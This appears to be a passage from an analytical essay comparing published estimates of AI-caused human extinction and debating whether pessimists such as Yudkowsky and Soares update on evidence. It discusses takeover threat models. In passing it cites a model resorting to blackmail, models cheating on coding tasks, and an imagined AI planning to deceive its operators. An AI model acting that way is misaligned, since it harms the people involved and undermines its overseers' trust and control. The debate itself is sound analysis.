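Their best-known statements since then have been conditional. Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, says "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", and the thesis of the 2025 book is also conditional. The exception is Yudkowsky's statement to the journalist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Roose reports this in a profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, but says only that it came up at their first meeting.

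In October 2025, according to RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), Soares thought it a good bet that a child born that day was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If nine in ten children who don't die that way finish school, this implies at least a 47% chance of dying from AI within about eighteen years. In October 2026, Gioino reported that Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have ten years left. That is about the same probability over a much shorter period. The change could mean only that he expects superintelligence sooner, not that he thinks it more dangerous once it exists.

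### Estimates from people who expect slower change

In the 2021 draft of his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith gave a far lower estimate than Soares. *AI Probability Trees* summarizes his reasoning in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step in Carlsmith's estimate | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI of the dangerous kind by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
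| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that only seem safe | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Such systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. If people can build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070, his original estimate is about 8% and Soares's is 90%. So they disagreed mainly about what happens once such AI is possible, and much less about when it will be.

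The number of steps also affects the estimate. Soares thinks that dividing a disaster into many stages tends to make it look too unlikely, because small underestimates at each stage compound. If Carlsmith had put each of his first five steps ten points higher, his total would have been 12%. Soares's own 2022 argument instead lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive, which makes survival look unlikely. He acknowledged that this could mislead, since people who can solve one of the problems are more likely to be able to solve the others. If people have a 60% chance of solving each of five problems and the chances are independent, they solve all five only 8% of the time, but if the same competence decides every case, the figure is 60%.

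Christiano, who expects a gradual rise, published several estimates in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% from AI that people build and 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later. He thought the 15% would rise to about 50% with no effort to prevent a takeover. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete at 20%, but the chance that they die because of a takeover at only 11%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future in those ten years. Anyone who quotes "Christiano's p(doom)" could therefore mean 11% or 46%. He added that his answer to such questions might be 33% one day and 66% another.

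A slower timetable doesn't always go with a low estimate of the risk. In *AI 2027*, the rise to superintelligence takes most of a year, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues still thought the ending in which nearly everyone dies was more likely than the hopeful one. Their judgment isn't a percentage, and it applies only if AI develops roughly as the scenario describes. Scott Alexander recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book but is much less certain of its main premise than they are, according to Collier.

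The podcaster Liron Shapira, who describes his views as Yudkowskian, gives 50% for doom and 10% for foom in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026). Even if a foom always led to doom, 40 of his 50 points would have to come from the 90% of cases without one, so by his estimates the chance of doom if there is no foom is at least 44%. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who has published disagreements with Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", gives 25% for doom in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026).

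| Who and when | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, some time before 2022 | About 50% | Humanity doesn't survive |
| Soares, 2021 | 77%, "a bit too low" | Catastrophe from AI by 2070 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | The same |
| Soares, July 2022 | Over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" |
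| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
| Yudkowsky, date unknown | 99.5% | AI kills Kevin Roose |
| Soares, October 2025 | About 47% or more | AI kills a newborn before the end of high school |
| Shapira, 2026 | 50% | Doom |
| Turner, 2026 | 25% | Doom |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI could kill all humans within a decade |
| Soares, October 2026 | Over 50% | Humanity doesn't have ten years left |

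The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which cover almost the same event over the same period. Hubinger is a safety researcher at Anthropic, and his estimate comes from Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Both figures are minimums, so the gap between the two men's actual estimates could be smaller or larger than the table shows.

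None of these numbers comes from a tested method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with an imaginary forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without evidence. Yudkowsky himself dislikes p(doom), partly because people with the same number may have different reasons for it. He wants estimates that depend on what people do, and would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. But the numbers still show whether a person's worry has grown or shrunk, as long as they refer to the same thing each time.

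### What a slower rise should do to the estimate

The effect of speed on the total is easy to work out if one makes up the inputs. Let p be the chance that people face a single critical try, with no opportunity to correct mistakes. Let a be the chance that they fail in that case, and b the chance that they fail when they can correct errors along the way. The total chance of failure is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

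Suppose a is 95%, and someone who once thought a single critical try was 90% likely now thinks it is 50% likely because the rise looks slower.

| Chance of failure when people can correct errors | Total before | Total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% | Down 26 points |
| 90% | 94.5% | 92.5% | Down 2 points |

The fall equals the change in p multiplied by the gap between a and b. It should be large for a person who expects correction to work fairly well and tiny for one who expects it to fail almost every time. An unchanged estimate suggests that the person thinks extra time helps very little.

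Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this in their book's online supplement, where they compare AI to dragons that people try to enslave while they are young. They argue that it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because the fully grown dragons will roast their owners.

There are two other ways to keep the total steady. One is to deny that a slower rise makes a single critical try much less likely, which follows from their view that there will be a first dangerous AI at any speed. The other is to have become more pessimistic for some other reason. In the top row, that reason would have to be strong enough to raise the chance of failure with correction from 30% to 82% to keep the total at 88.5% after p falls to 50%.

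### The charge of failing to update

Collier's review of the book accuses its authors of being "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they don't revise their starting beliefs when evidence comes in. In the 2000s, she writes, Yudkowsky imagined hand-written AIs, and he was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake. AI then developed through neural networks, but his conclusion stayed the same. In 2006 he argued that a hand-written AI would undergo an extreme change of values as it improved itself. The book argues instead that nobody can choose the values that training produces.

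Collier thinks some of the new facts should have made the authors more hopeful. The most capable AIs learn from human writing, which contains human values, and when they have acted against people's interests, their motives have been familiar. She finds the book "selectively permeable to evidence", because it uses facts about present AIs where they support the thesis and abstract reasoning where they don't. When an argument that once made somebody nearly certain turns out to rest on the wrong kind of AI, they should be less certain until they have an equally strong replacement.

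Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and argue that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that cheated on coding tasks and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler too, so all six fit a theory of human drives better. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence.

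Barnett and colleagues also reject the dragon analogy. Nobody has raised a dragon, so nobody knows whether having more time with a young one helps. People do have some experience with AI, and trial and error made language models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In terms of the worked example, they argue that b is low.

The criticism is strongest for the period since 2022. Kraus notes that much has changed in AI since then while Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable. Turner came from the same online community as many of Yudkowsky's supporters, yet he believes technical alignment research is going better than expected. It isn't obvious why none of this progress has changed Yudkowsky's or Soares's estimates.

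### Was speed ever the main reason?

The simplest defence is that Yudkowsky and Soares had little to update, because their pessimism never depended on a rise within weeks. Yudkowsky said this in 2008 and told Collier the same. Soares told Carlsmith in 2021 that his views didn't strongly rely on AI speeding up AI research before it became dangerous.

The reasons in "Death with Dignity" support this defence. Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who finds signs that an AI may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers go ahead anyway, since the signs aren't conclusive and other companies are close behind. He thought that even if the most cautious companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This could happen no matter how slowly the AI had developed.

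Soares's reasons in 2022 were also mostly about competence. For things to go well, he thought, one organisation would need a long lead, its researchers would have to notice every fatal problem early, and its managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. He pointed to the pandemic, when the American government banned private Covid tests and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He saw no reason to expect governments to respond better to a warning about AI.

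Events like these, the switch to trained networks that nobody can read, and faster progress in AI could each have pushed the estimate up while the claims about speed became weaker. In Soares's 2021 calculation, certainty that the dangerous kind of AI would be feasible by 2070 would raise the total from 77% to 90%. A writer may also come to expect AI to arrive sooner but take longer to get from human level to superintelligence, since the two are compatible.

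But speed still played some part. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) begins its ten reasons with the claim that an AI capable of general scientific reasoning is likely to vastly outperform people "immediately (or very quickly)". Soares's 2022 list also includes time. He thought a larger lead might give a project three years instead of six months to solve alignment after reaching human-level AI, and that this would help. One reader complained that he had left out the possibility of a very slow takeoff.

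Soares's 2021 exchange with Carlsmith suggests that Soares's view depends more on progress being abrupt than on it happening soon. He argued that someone who is 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of its effect. He also said he could do more with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers than with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only a few hundred feet and took time to develop the range to cross the Atlantic, but he found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. If Soares is right, even a rise that takes years could include a step that people aren't ready for, so slowing it would reduce the risk by less than the worked example suggests.

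Defenders have a separate answer to the charge that the pessimists' theory can't be tested. Imagine two people watching a burning house with a dog inside. Both expect the fire to grow, but only one expects it to kill the dog, so the growing fire can't settle their disagreement. Similarly, pessimists' predictions could be tested against those of people who thought general AI was generations away, but not against those of people who expect the same AI and a happier ending. By this argument, the optimists' theory is just as hard to test before the end. A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues also objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence can count.

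This is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify an estimate that never moves. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and thinks chatbots as well behaved as today's would be 80% likely if that is true and 95% likely if it is false. Seeing such chatbots should lower their estimate only slightly, to 94%. With 40% in place of 80%, it should fall to 89%. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear in advance how well they expected such systems to behave, so nobody can check whether they have updated enough.

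In 2022, Soares said his whole argument would fail if humanity were about to become much more competent at handling AI than it seems to be at everything else.
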